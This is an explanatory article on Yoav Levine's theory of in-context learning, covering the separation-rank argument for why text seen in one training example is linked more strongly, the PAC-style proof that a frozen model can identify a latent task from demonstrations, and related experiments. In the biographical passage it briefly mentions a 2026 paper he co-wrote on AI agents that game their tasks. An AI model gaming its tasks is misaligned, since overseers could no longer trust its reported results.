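# Yoav Levine's theory of in-context learning

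## In-context learning and the two questions Levine's papers ask

In-context learning is what happens when a language model does a task better because its input contains examples of that task, while the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix how it turns input into output) stay as they were. The computer scientist Yoav Levine co-wrote two theoretical papers on the subject, one about how models link pieces of text and one about when a handful of examples is provably enough. A prompt for sorting film reviews shows the phenomenon:

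```
Two hours I will never get back. -> Negative
I laughed until the credits rolled. -> Positive
The plot makes no sense at all. -> Negative
A quiet, lovely film. ->
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, each an input with its label. The fourth is an input without a label. No line describes the task. The model receives the lines as a single string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To classify the fourth input, the user compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as continuations and takes the larger. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, scored OpenAI's model GPT-3 in essentially this way on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Without the three demonstrations, a likely continuation of "A quiet, lovely film" is more of the review, perhaps a sentence about the lead actor.

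### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the GPT-3 puzzle

A language model gets its weights from pretraining, a long series of small adjustments that each make the model slightly better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. The text is too long for the model to process all at once, so developers cut it into chunks, called training examples. The term can be misleading, because a training example in this sense has no label and need not show any task.

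Each training example for GPT-3 was a chunk of 2,048 tokens. Brown and colleagues trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 146 million chunks. They packed several shorter documents into one chunk and separated the unrelated documents with a special marker. The weights change a little after each batch of chunks, and the model carries information from one batch to a later one only through those changes.

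Before 2020, people usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put demonstrations in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100, which was as many as would fit in it. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, scored 69.0. The comparison was uneven, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and BERT-Large 355 million, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Prompting had not overtaken fine-tuning, but it was surprising that a model could do these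 tasks at all from demonstrations in its prompt.

In-context learning was surprising because its prompts are odd text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. An encyclopedia biography would normally go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and would hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". A string with several such jumps is very improbable under the distribution of the pretraining text, so one might expect a model to handle it badly.

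GPT-3's use of demonstrations is less odd given that web pages contain quizzes, glossaries and lists of translations. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a single stretch of pretraining text sometimes contains repeated small tasks. But it is still odd, because nobody had built GPT-3's training data around demonstrations.

### Two questions and two senses of "in-context"

Suppose one web page explains that an endorheic basin has no outlet to the ocean, and another mentions that the Caspian Sea lies in an endorheic basin. If both sentences are in the same training example, the network processes them together, layer by layer, and can relate any word of one to any word of the other. If they are in different training examples, the definition can affect how the network processes the other sentence only through the small change it made to the weights. In *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*,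 Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021) ask which connections a model can make only when texts appear in one input, or makes better that way than when they appear in separate training steps. They quantify the difference with separation rank, a measure of how far a function of two texts is from treating them independently.

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (NeurIPS 2023), Wies, Levine and Shashua ask instead under what conditions one can prove that a pretrained model with frozen weights will do a task well when given demonstrations of it, and how many demonstrations that takes.

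Both papers have "in-context learning" in their titles, but they use the phrase differently. Levine and colleagues use "in-context" to mean "in the same training example". Their theorem is about pretraining and involves no demonstrations or labels, and the two sentences it compares could be any two in the corpus. They claim that a model links texts from the same training example more strongly than texts from different ones, and they call this tendency the in-context bias. For Wies and colleagues, the context is a prompt written after pretraining has ended, and learning means getting better at a task because of the demonstrations in it. They cite the earlier paper as related work, but their guarantees rest on assumptions about the pretraining text and do not use the earlier paper's result. The two subjects overlap in one respect, because a prompt is also a single input and the network therefore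 receives the demonstrations and the new case together.

Levine is the first of six authors on the earlier paper, with Noam Wies, Daniel Jannai, Dan Navon, Yedid Hoshen and Amnon Shashua. On the later paper, Wies is first, Levine second and Shashua third. All of them gave the Hebrew University of Jerusalem as their affiliation.

Levine took a master's degree in physics at the Weizmann Institute before his doctorate in computer science at the Hebrew University under Shashua, the founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. His thesis applies deep networks to many-body quantum physics and to language. Hebrew University lists his graduation as 2023, but Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Yoav Levine* page dates the degree to 2022. By January 2023 he was co-chief scientist of AI21 Labs, an Israeli language-model company that Shashua co-founded, according to the Technion's announcement of a lecture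 he gave that month, *Theoretical and practical principles for designing, training, and deploying huge language models* (2023). He has been a senior lecturer at Tel Aviv University since 2025, and is also listed there in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote on AI agents that game their tasks. Calcalist's *Shashua's stealth AI startup raises hundreds of millions* also names him and Wies among the founders of AAI, or doubleAI, a company that Shashua started in 2023.

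### What it means to learn a task from a prompt

Proving that a model does a task well requires a precise definition of "well". Wies and colleagues take theirs from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

Two tolerances are fixed before learning starts. The accuracy ε (epsilon) is how far the learner's error rate may exceed the lowest achievable error rate. The confidence parameter δ (delta) is how often the learner may miss that target because it happened to get unrepresentative examples. A task is learnable if, for every choice of the two tolerances, some finite number of examples is enough. That number is the sample complexity, and it usually grows as the tolerances shrink.

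The lowest achievable error rate is generally not zero. Suppose a review reads only "Well, that was a film." If 60% of the people who write this disliked the film, then "Negative" is the best possible label, but it is still wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error rate is the average of this unavoidable error over all the reviews that might come up. It shouldn't be counted against a learner, because no learner can beat it.

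Suppose the Bayes error rate for film reviews is 6%, and we choose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The guarantee is that, with enough demonstrations, the model's error rate is at most 11%, except with a probability of at most 1%. This probability is over the random choice of both the demonstrations and the pretraining text. The definition treats the demonstrations as independent random draws from the task, so the guarantee doesn't cover demonstrations chosen by a person who wants to mislead the model or just has unusual preferences.

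In PAC learning, the learner can ordinarily build a new rule from the examples. Wies and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed after pretraining, so demonstrations can affect its output only through the prompt. They also require the same frozen model to meet the standard on every task in a family. Without that requirement, a model pretrained only for film reviews could count as a success.

### How a few demonstrations can single out a task

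Proving that any model meets such a standard requires an assumption about its pretraining text. Xie and colleagues and Wies and colleagues both assume a mixture of latent tasks. For each training example, a source is chosen at random, such as encyclopedia biographies, film reviews with ratings, or recipes, and that source then generates the text. Some sources are more common than others. The sources are latent because the text isn't labeled with its source. A model that predicts such a mixture well has to infer the source from the words so far, since the best guess for the next word depends on it.

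A prompt gives the same model the same kind of evidence. The rule for weighing it is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form needs only two tasks. Let the true task have a prior probability of 0.01, meaning that it produced 1% of the pretraining text, and let its one rival have the other 0.99. Suppose each demonstration favours the true task by 2 nats. A nat is a unit of log-likelihood on the natural-logarithm scale, so 2 nats means that the demonstration is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under the true task as under the rival. Treat the demonstrations as independent, and their factors multiply. After k of them,

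$$\frac{P(\text{true task} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\, e^{2k}.$$

With k = 3, the odds are 403/99, or about 4 to 1, and the true task's posterior probability (its probability in light of the prompt) is about 0.80. The model's prediction is the average of the predictions under the two tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose the probability of "Positive" for the unlabelled review is 0.9 under the true task and 0.2 under the rival, and that the review itself provides no evidence about which task is the true one.

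| Demonstrations | Posterior of the true task | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

One demonstration has little effect here. The third changes the answer from "Negative" to "Positive", and demonstrations after the fifth add almost nothing. A rarer task needs only a few more demonstrations: if the true task had a prior of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, fewer than five extra would make up the difference. Similarity between tasks raises the number much more. With an advantage of 0.2 nats per demonstration instead of 2, it takes 23 demonstrations to make the two tasks equally likely.

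Real demonstrations vary in how much they contribute, rather than each adding exactly 2 nats. Some strongly favour the true task, and a few may favour the rival. The average advantage over demonstrations that the true task generates is the KL divergence between the two tasks, and δ has to cover cases where a short run of demonstrations falls well below that average.

The calculation also largely explains why the odd-looking prompts can work. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. If the jump from one review's label to an unrelated review is a one-in-a-million event under both tasks, it shrinks both likelihoods a millionfold and leaves the ratio unchanged. But if the jump is less likely under the true task than under the rival, it shifts the ratio toward the rival. Xie and colleagues therefore require that the evidence in each demonstration outweigh the error that the jumps can introduce,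 and they prove that the prediction then approaches the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. They also trained small models on artificial text built as a mixture of this kind. The models learned in context, and the mixture structure was crucial to this. These results support the mechanism, though the data were made to fit the assumption.

GPT-3 may show the same pattern. The LAMBADA test requires a model to supply the last word of a passage, but the model can't tell from the passage alone that exactly one word is wanted. Brown and colleagues measured 76.2% accuracy with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, and guess that a model needs more than one example to recognise the task's pattern. The result without demonstrations isn't directly comparable with the others, because its prompt had a different format.

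Under Bayes' rule, a task with a prior of zero stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. If models can also use a prompt to learn rules that pretraining never supplied, something other than this calculation must explain it. Brown and colleagues did not take a side when they named the phenomenon in 2020. They meant "in-context learning" to cover both learning a new task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training.

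## Why text seen together in training is linked more strongly

To derive the in-context bias, Levine and colleagues compare two ways of giving a model a pair of sentences such as the definition of an endorheic basin and the one about the Caspian Sea. Either a single input contains both, or, in the separate case, the model receives the definition alone, its weights change by one gradient step, and it receives the Caspian sentence afterwards. A gradient step moves each weight θ slightly, in the direction that makes the definition more probable:

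$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\text{definition})}{\partial \theta_t}$$

The loss 𝓛 is high when the model gives the text a low probability, and η (eta) is the learning rate, commonly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

In real training, many other steps usually come between two related sentences. Consecutive steps are the easier case for the model, so a limit on what it can do there should also hold when the steps are far apart. But the theorem covers only one small update, while in real training a fact that appears on ten thousand web pages produces ten thousand of them.

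### Separation rank

The paper compares the two cases by separation rank. The separation rank of a function of A and B is the smallest number of terms needed to write it as a sum, where each term is a function of A times a function of B.

For two ordinary variables a and b, the product ab has rank 1. So does 1 + a + b + ab, despite its four terms, because it equals (1 + a)(1 + b). The sum a + b has rank 2 because it can't be written as one function of a times one function of b. The square (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² and has rank 3, and in general (a + b)ⁿ has rank n + 1.

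A function of rank 1 can't check whether two things fit together. Suppose 100 sentences match 100 definitions one to one. A function that equals 1 for the matching pairs and 0 for all others has rank 100.

Exact rank also counts terms that are too small to matter. The function ab + 0.000001a²b² has rank 2, but for a and b between −1 and 1 it stays within a millionth of ab. Levine and colleagues therefore use the ε-separation rank, which is the lowest rank of any function that stays within ε of the original everywhere. With ε set to a millionth, the example has ε-separation rank 1. (This ε is an error in the function's value and is unrelated to the accuracy ε of PAC learning.)

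### How the learning rate makes terms negligible

The proof concerns a simplified transformer. Each layer of a transformer compares every token's vector with the others and uses the results as weights in a sum of vectors. Ordinary transformers pass these results through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and apply a non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Levine and colleagues leave out both. They accept that this weakens the network, but argue that comparisons between simplified transformers still apply to ordinary ones, because earlier predictions from the same simplification held up in experiments on common transformers.

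Without softmax and ReLU, a layer's output is a polynomial of degree 3, because each term multiplies three input numbers, two from the comparison and one from the vector being added up. Each further layer triples the degree, so L layers give a polynomial of degree 3^L, which is 531,441 for 12 layers.

A toy network with two layers and one number per sentence shows the role of the learning rate. If a stands for the definition and b for the Caspian sentence, the network computes something like (a + b)⁹ when both are in one input. This expands to ten terms, with coefficients from 1 to 126. When a = b = 1, dropping any term changes the value by at least 1.

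In the separate case, the gradient step has already altered the word vectors that the Caspian sentence uses, so b becomes b + ηa:

$$(b+\eta a)^9 = b^9 + 9\eta\, a b^8 + 36\eta^2 a^2 b^7 + 84\eta^3 a^3 b^6 + \dots$$

With η = 10⁻⁴, the coefficients after the leading 1 are 9 × 10⁻⁴, 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 8.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The exact rank is still ten, but two terms are enough at a tolerance of one millionth. The gradient step also changes the network's other weights, but this doesn't add to the count, because anything that depends only on the definition can go into the definition's factor of a product.

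A real word vector has d numbers instead of one, where d is the width of the network. A term is then a way of distributing K = 3^L powers over the d entries. The number of ways grows roughly like K^d when K is large, so the logarithm of that number grows like L·d. In the separate case, the surviving terms take only about a fraction η of their factors from the definition. Around that typical split, the definition's power in each entry varies over a range of about √(ηK), and the Caspian sentence's over about √K. The product of these ranges is K√η possibilities per entry instead of K, and the base-3 logarithm of K√η is L − 0.5·log₃(1/η).

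These are the two bounds in the paper, up to constant multiples and logarithmic factors:

| Arrangement | Order of the logarithm of the separation rank |
|---|---|
| Both sentences in one input | L·d |
| One gradient step between them | [L − 0.5·log₃(1/η)]·d |

The subtracted amount is about 4.2 layers when η is 10⁻⁴ and 6.3 when η is 10⁻⁶. Levine and colleagues call this a guaranteed deficit of about six layers, which would mean that a network that received the sentences separately could link them no better than a network about six layers shallower that received them together.

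### Why the six layers are not a measured deficit

The paper's proofs don't support stating the difference as a number of layers. A bound of order L·d can hide any constant multiple, and a difference of six layers means little when L is multiplied by about 4 in one bound and about 1/8 in the other. In the appendices, the upper bound for separate steps is about (4L − 0.5·log₃(1/η))·d. For sentences in one input, the proof shows that some choice of weights reaches about L·d/8.

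The upper bound for separate steps also requires a deep network, with 3^L greater than 2(1 + η)d/η. At a width d of 1,024, that means at least 16 layers for a learning rate η of 10⁻⁴ and 20 for 10⁻⁶. With 16 layers and the larger learning rate, the leading terms give an upper bound of about 60d for separate steps and a lower bound of about 2d for a shared input. These bounds don't prove a gap, because the upper bound for separate steps is not below the lower bound for a shared input.

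For a network of that size with 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison step), the floor also holds only if the tolerance ε is below 10⁻⁴⁴⁰⁰. Finite precision was the reason for introducing ε, but no language model is trained or run at anything close to that precision.

The claim could still be true. Levine and colleagues note that their bound for separate steps may not be tight, so the true handicap could be much larger than six layers. As a hint of this, they cite work by Roberts and colleagues on T5, a Google language model. A 48-layer T5 given only a question did about as well as models of 12 to 24 layers that were also given documents containing the answer. That would make the handicap a fraction of the depth rather than a fixed number of layers, although factors other than expressive power may contribute to the result.

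The theorem for a shared input is about expressive power. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The mathematics gives a plausible mechanism, in which small updates suppress complicated interactions between texts. Experiments are needed to tell whether this mechanism matters in practice.

### The two experiments in the 2022 paper

Levine and colleagues first tested sentence similarity, a task in which a model judges how close two sentences are in meaning. They continued pretraining the language model RoBERTa-base on the task's text, a method called task-adaptive pretraining. They added related sentences to that text from a pool of 100 million in Wikipedia. A sentence counted as related if its vector, produced by another model, had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the task sentence's vector.

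Four versions used the same data and differed only in how they arranged it. Each version put the Wikipedia sentences either in the same training example as a task sentence or in separate examples in the same batch, and used either the task sentence's own neighbours or random picks from the pool of neighbours.

| Training after ordinary pretraining | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5 |
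| Task text only | 59.8 |
| Random Wikipedia sentences, same batch | 58.4 |
| Neighbours, same batch | 58.8 |
| Random Wikipedia sentences, same training example | 60.0 |
| Neighbours, same training example | 61.0 |

Moving the neighbours from the same batch into the same training example raised the score by 2.2 points. But the same move raised it by 1.6 points for random sentences, so most of the gain did not come from linking related text. Levine and colleagues suggest that training examples made up only of Wikipedia sentences dilute the signal from the task. Relatedness helped by 1.0 point within a training example and by 0.4 within a batch, and only this 0.6-point difference is specific to the theory. On one of the seven tests, the version that was best overall scored 66.2, while training on the task text alone gave 70.6.

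Their second experiment, kNN-Pretraining, needs no task. It is named after k-nearest neighbours, the method used to find similar sentences. They trained a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model on Wikipedia for 200,000 steps in the usual way, then for another 20,000 steps in which half of each batch consisted of examples built from similar sentences in different places in Wikipedia. They then asked it 20,000 factual questions without supplying any documents, and it answered about 250 correctly. Three ordinary models trained for the same total number of steps each answered fewer than 50 correctly.

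Even so, 250 out of 20,000 is 1.25%. Levine and colleagues also didn't test a version with random sentences grouped together, which the first experiment shows to be an important control. On three language-understanding tests, the gains over the ordinary models' average were 0.4, 1.0 and 5.2 points. The largest gain came from a test whose standard development set has only 71 questions. On a set that size, the lead over the best ordinary model, 56.3% to 54.9%, amounts to one question. Levine and colleagues also tried a smaller model and switching to grouped sentences later, and report that longer ordinary pretraining seemed to make the grouping more effective.

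### Grouping whole documents

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *In-context Pretraining*. They trained models of 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens of web text, and changed only the order of the documents. Their program linked each document to its ten nearest neighbours, then traced a path through the collection, moving each time to the most similar unvisited document so that none appeared twice. It cut the path into training examples of 8,192 tokens, which placed related documents in the same input.

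Shi and colleagues cite Levine and colleagues as an example of a simpler method that groups each document with its nearest neighbours, so a document close to many others can appear repeatedly. With the same number of training steps, this method did worse than random order on most tests. On text classification with 32 demonstrations, it scored more than four points below random order, while the path method scored about five points above it. Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results to the repeated documents, which make the training data less varied. The version they tested differs somewhat from Levine and colleagues' 2022 method, which grouped sentences, used these groups for half of each batch, and was applied only near the end of training.

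The results also depended on where the needed information was. On questions about a passage in the prompt, the path method raised the average score from 37.6 to 43.2. On HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining several documents, the score rose from 10.5 to 21.9. But on factual questions without any documents, the path method scored the same as random order on one set (17.0) and slightly lower on another (48.0 against 49.3). kNN-Pretraining had shown its fivefold gain on this kind of test. Grouping documents seems to have taught these models to use what is in their input, without improving their recall from their weights.

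Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, did find better recall when they aimed the training at particular questions. They do not cite Levine's work, but their experiment bears directly on it. They continued the pretraining of existing models on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA, then fine-tuned the models to recall the relevant articles from memory and answer. For each question the benchmark lists the necessary articles along with distractors, and the researchers drew the articles for a training example from one such list. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model:

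| Arrangement of the articles | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One per training example | 58.6 |
| Two per training example, new pairs in every pass through the data | 63.7 |
| The same, but with attention between the two articles switched off | 61.2 |
| Two per training example, same pairs and order in every pass | 57.0 |
| Same pairs, order reshuffled in every pass | 61.2 |

The most informative test switched off attention between the two articles, so they still shared a training example but the network couldn't relate the words of one to the words of the other. About half of the gain from pairing disappeared. With batches twice as large, almost all of it did. Accuracy was then 60.1% without pairing, 60.3% with pairing but no attention between the articles, and 65.7% with both. So the gain comes from processing the articles jointly, as the 2022 theory would predict.

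The result for fixed pairs is harder to reconcile with the theory, since sharing an input every time should be at least as good as sharing one occasionally. Prato and colleagues suggest that a constant context makes an article harder to recall outside that context. Chance may also have contributed. In a list of ten articles, a random pairing puts two particular articles together only one time in nine, so with fixed pairs, most of the useful pairings may never have occurred. Putting ten articles in each training example also raised the share of recalled articles with wrong content from 15.5% to 47.4%. Grouping took more computation too, because the models had to process more articles before their training loss levelled off.

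### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The basin example is a two-hop question. To say whether the Caspian Sea has an outlet, a model must link the sea to its type of basin, and that type to its definition. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on invented facts in separate documents, and it then failed completely at such questions when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. It had some success when the two facts were in the same document during fine-tuning, or when both were in the prompt.

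How often models fail varies with the fact that links the two others. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tests models on questions that combine two facts they already know, excluding questions they could guess. The best models combined the facts more than 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The learning rate can't explain that difference, since it doesn't depend on the kind of fact. Another possible cause, described in the survey of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that models often retrieve the linking fact correctly but fail to use it in their later layers.

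The comparison in Levine's theorem also corresponds to a practical choice between putting a document in the prompt and fine-tuning on it before asking a question. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared these options using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), which doesn't cite Levine. One of their datasets contains statements about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When asked who directed the film, the model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on statements that put the name first.

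Small updates don't fully explain this either. The same updates were enough to make the fine-tuned model strongly prefer names it had learned to produce in other statements, so the problem was at least partly the direction in which it had learned the facts. The theorem does not distinguish between directions.

The prompt also had an advantage over fine-tuning on a larger set of 2,200 short articles about invented categories, used to test reversed statements and chains of two facts. The researchers put only an eighth of these articles in the prompt because longer prompts caused interference. The advantage was minimal for categories with only one fact in the training text. A smaller version of the model did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on some of the tests.

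One finding by Lampinen and colleagues goes against the advice to keep related text together. When they added rephrased versions of the facts to the fine-tuning data, splitting the documents into single sentences consistently improved the results. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence if the text before it already makes that sentence likely. Without the rephrasings, splitting sometimes made the results worse. Whether to group text may therefore depend on whether the neighbouring sentences add information or repeat it.

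To improve fine-tuning, they had the model draw inferences while the documents were in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on both the documents and those inferences. This often worked better than leaving the documents in the prompt. Unlike Levine's kNN-Pretraining, which only places two texts side by side, this method writes out the connection between them as new text.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, apply a similar idea to pretraining itself. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the procedure starts with a search for pairs of similar documents in the pretraining text. A model then learns to generate one document of a pair from the other, so both appear in one input. This model writes many new documents from randomly chosen existing ones, and the final model trains on the original and new text together. Yang and colleagues tested the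 method on a model with 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens, and report strong performance against alternatives with the same computing budget. The new documents were more than paraphrases. Yang and colleagues' interpretation, again Bayesian, is that the generating model infers a concept the two documents share and then writes a new document about it.

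## The proof that a prompt can identify a learned task

The model in Yang and colleagues' procedure may infer what two documents have in common. Wies and colleagues base a theorem about prompts on the same kind of inference. They prove that if the pretraining text is a mixture of latent tasks and four assumptions hold, a frozen model given enough demonstrations of one of those tasks will do it almost as well as possible.

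### The definition of in-context learnability

A prompt p consists of k demonstrations, each followed by a newline delimiter. A new input x follows the prompt. The model's in-context loss L is the share of new inputs for which its most probable label is wrong.

A class of tasks is in-context learnable if some pretraining procedure has two finite thresholds for each choice of ε and δ, one for the number of training examples n and one for the number of demonstrations k. When n and k exceed their thresholds, every task in the class must satisfy

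$$L_{\text{in-context}} - \text{Bayes error rate} \le \epsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε and δ are the PAC tolerances for accuracy and confidence, and the same frozen weights must meet the standard for every task.

### The four assumptions

In Wies and colleagues' notation, a latent task φ has prior probability P(φ), and its distribution P_φ generates the T tokens of a training example. A demonstration is also T tokens from P_φ, and its last token is the label. If the task is rating film reviews, the pretraining text already contains reviews followed by ratings, and the correct label is the rating most likely to follow the review under P_φ.

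The first assumption is accurate pretraining. With enough training examples, the model's probability for the next token is within some small error Δ_pre of the true probability under the mixture P_D:

$$\left|P_D(o_t \mid o_1 \dots o_{t-1}) - f_\theta(o_t \mid o_1 \dots o_{t-1})\right| < \Delta_{\text{pre}}$$

This must hold after every possible preceding string, including prompts unlike anything in the pretraining text. The number of training examples may grow polynomially in 1/Δ_pre and 1/δ.

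Next, texts on either side of a newline must be nearly independent within each task. For some constant c₁ between 0 and 1, any two strings s₁ and s₂ satisfy

$$c_1 \le \frac{P_\varphi(s_1 \oplus \text{newline})\,P_\varphi(s_2)}{P_\varphi(s_1 \oplus \text{newline} \oplus s_2)} \le \frac{1}{c_1},$$

where ⊕ joins strings. Exact independence gives c₁ = 1. The assumption applies to each task separately, and it would defeat the purpose if it applied to the mixture as a whole. Knowing that the text so far consists of film reviews makes another review more likely, and the model needs that dependence to learn anything from the prompt.

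The third assumption is that every token's probability exceeds a positive constant c₂, so P_φ(σ | s) > c₂ for any token σ, any preceding string s and any task. Otherwise, the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" might have probability zero under every task, and Bayes' rule could not be used to compare the tasks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ must be below 1/50,000, since the probabilities sum to one.

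Finally, every task has a prior probability of at least c₃ > 0, so none is too rare to identify. This also limits the mixture to 1/c₃ tasks.

### Why wrong tasks lose

Call the true task φ\* and take one rival φ. As in the two-task calculation, what matters is the ratio of the probabilities that the two tasks give the prompt. If the demonstrations were exactly independent, this ratio would be a product with one factor per demonstration, and its logarithm would be a sum. The assumptions allow Wies and colleagues to use the sum anyway, at a price:

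$$\log\frac{P_\varphi(p)}{P_{\varphi^*}(p)} \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P_\varphi(x_i \oplus y_i)}{P_{\varphi^*}(x_i \oplus y_i)} + 4k\log\frac{1}{c_1c_2}$$

The last term allows for everything unnatural about the prompt. The c₁ part covers the joins between demonstrations. The c₂ part covers any wrong labels and the inserted newlines, which might be much more probable under one task than the other.

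On average, each term in the sum equals minus the KL divergence between the true task and the rival, written KL below. A particular set of demonstrations can be unlucky, so the proof needs a limit on bad luck. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. The terms are bounded because each of the T tokens can shift the log-ratio by at most log(1/c₂) in either direction. If

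$$k > \frac{16\,T^2\log^2(1/c_2)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}^2},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ the demonstrations supply at least half of the evidence expected of them. Half of the KL divergence, minus the allowance, leaves

$$\frac{P_\varphi(p)}{P_{\varphi^*}(p)} < \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2}\left(\mathrm{KL} - 8\log\frac{1}{c_1c_2}\right)\right).$$

The core of Lemma 1 is that the rival's relative likelihood shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations if the KL divergence exceeds 8·log(1/(c₁c₂)). Below that level the exponent is positive, so the bound is not useful.

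### Why wrong labels do no harm

Lemma 1 still holds for prompts with randomly flipped labels. The proof compares the demonstrations as if their labels were correct, then counts the difference against the allowance. A label is a single token, so changing it alters its probability under either task by a factor of at most 1/c₂.

The task can be identified despite this penalty because of the separation requirement. The requirement is that the KL divergence between two tasks be more than eight times log(1/c₂), which is the most the label can contribute. More than seven-eighths of the required minimum must therefore come from the inputs. A prompt full of film reviews identifies the film-review task even if every rating is wrong, and the model then rates the next review as it learned to do in pretraining.

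Wies and colleagues add in a footnote that labels should matter when they are the main difference between two tasks. The lemma does not cover such pairs, because their KL divergence is too small.

### From the right task to the right label

Identifying the task is useful only if it leads to the right answer. Theorem 1 deals with this step through the margin, the gap in probability between the best label y and a rival label ỹ for the input x. Write Δ for this margin under the true task. With enough demonstrations, the margin under the mixture given the prompt is, with probability at least 1 − δ, greater than

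$$\frac{\Delta}{2} + c_1^2 - 1.$$

Suppose the true task gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 and "Negative" 0.1, so the margin is 0.8. The prompted margin is then above 0.4 if c₁ = 1 and above 0.30 if c₁ = 0.95.

The proof writes the mixture's prediction as an average over tasks and separates the true task's share from the rest. The new input is a complication, because it is evidence about the task too, and it may happen to be much more typical of a rival. The token floor limits how much a single input of up to T tokens can favour the rival to a factor of c₂^(−T). The prior can favour the rivals by a further factor of up to 1/c₃. So the prompt must push each rival's relative likelihood below

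$$\frac{\Delta\, c_1^2\, c_2^{T}\, c_3}{5}.$$

This is a tiny number, but exponential shrinkage reaches it quickly. The logarithm of its inverse grows only linearly with T.

Theorem 2 also accounts for the error remaining after pretraining and shows that the whole class is learnable. It requires every task to have a margin of at least 4(1 − c₁²). Since no margin exceeds 1, c₁ must be at least about 0.87. The proof treats inputs differently depending on how close the decision is.

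If the margin is at least 8Δ_pre, the prompted margin is at least a quarter as large, so it is at least 2Δ_pre. The trained model's estimate of each label's probability is off by less than Δ_pre, which is too little to reverse the order of the labels, so the model gives the best possible answer.

If the margin is smaller than 8Δ_pre, the model may choose the wrong label, but this adds less than 8Δ_pre to the error rate. For a review that would be labeled "Positive" 52% of the time and "Negative" 48% of the time, choosing "Negative" raises the error rate on that review from 48% to 52%. Setting Δ_pre to ε/8 keeps the extra error below ε on every such input. For ε = 0.05, pretraining must get every next-token probability right to within 0.00625.

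### How many demonstrations suffice

For example, suppose the demonstrations have T = 100 tokens, independence is exact (c₁ = 1), the token floor is c₂ = 10⁻⁶, the KL divergence between the true task and its rival is 200 nats, and δ = 0.05. Then log(1/c₂) is 13.8, and the required separation is 8 × 13.8, or about 110.5 nats, which these tasks meet.

Hoeffding's condition gives

$$k > \frac{16 \times 100^2 \times 13.8^2 \times \log 20}{200^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

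The prompt also has to outweigh the new input and the prior. Each demonstration contributes about 45 nats after the deductions, so this takes only about 31 demonstrations, even with a prior of 1 in 10,000 for the true task. The large number comes entirely from guarding against an unlucky sample.

Lemma 1 covers one rival at a time, but the true task has to beat all of them with the same prompt. The printed proof omits this step, which a union bound supplies by dividing the permitted failure probability among the rivals. With 10,000 tasks, log(1/0.05) becomes log(10,000/0.05), which raises the sufficient number of demonstrations to about 9,300, four times the number that suffices for one rival.

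At 100 tokens each, 2,300 demonstrations take up 230,000 tokens, while GPT-3's 2,048-token context window could fit only about 20. The bound shows that 2,300 demonstrations are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. Fewer would very probably be enough here, because an average demonstration favours the true task by 200 nats, or a factor of e²⁰⁰. In the earlier example, 2 nats per demonstration were enough to identify the task after a handful of demonstrations.

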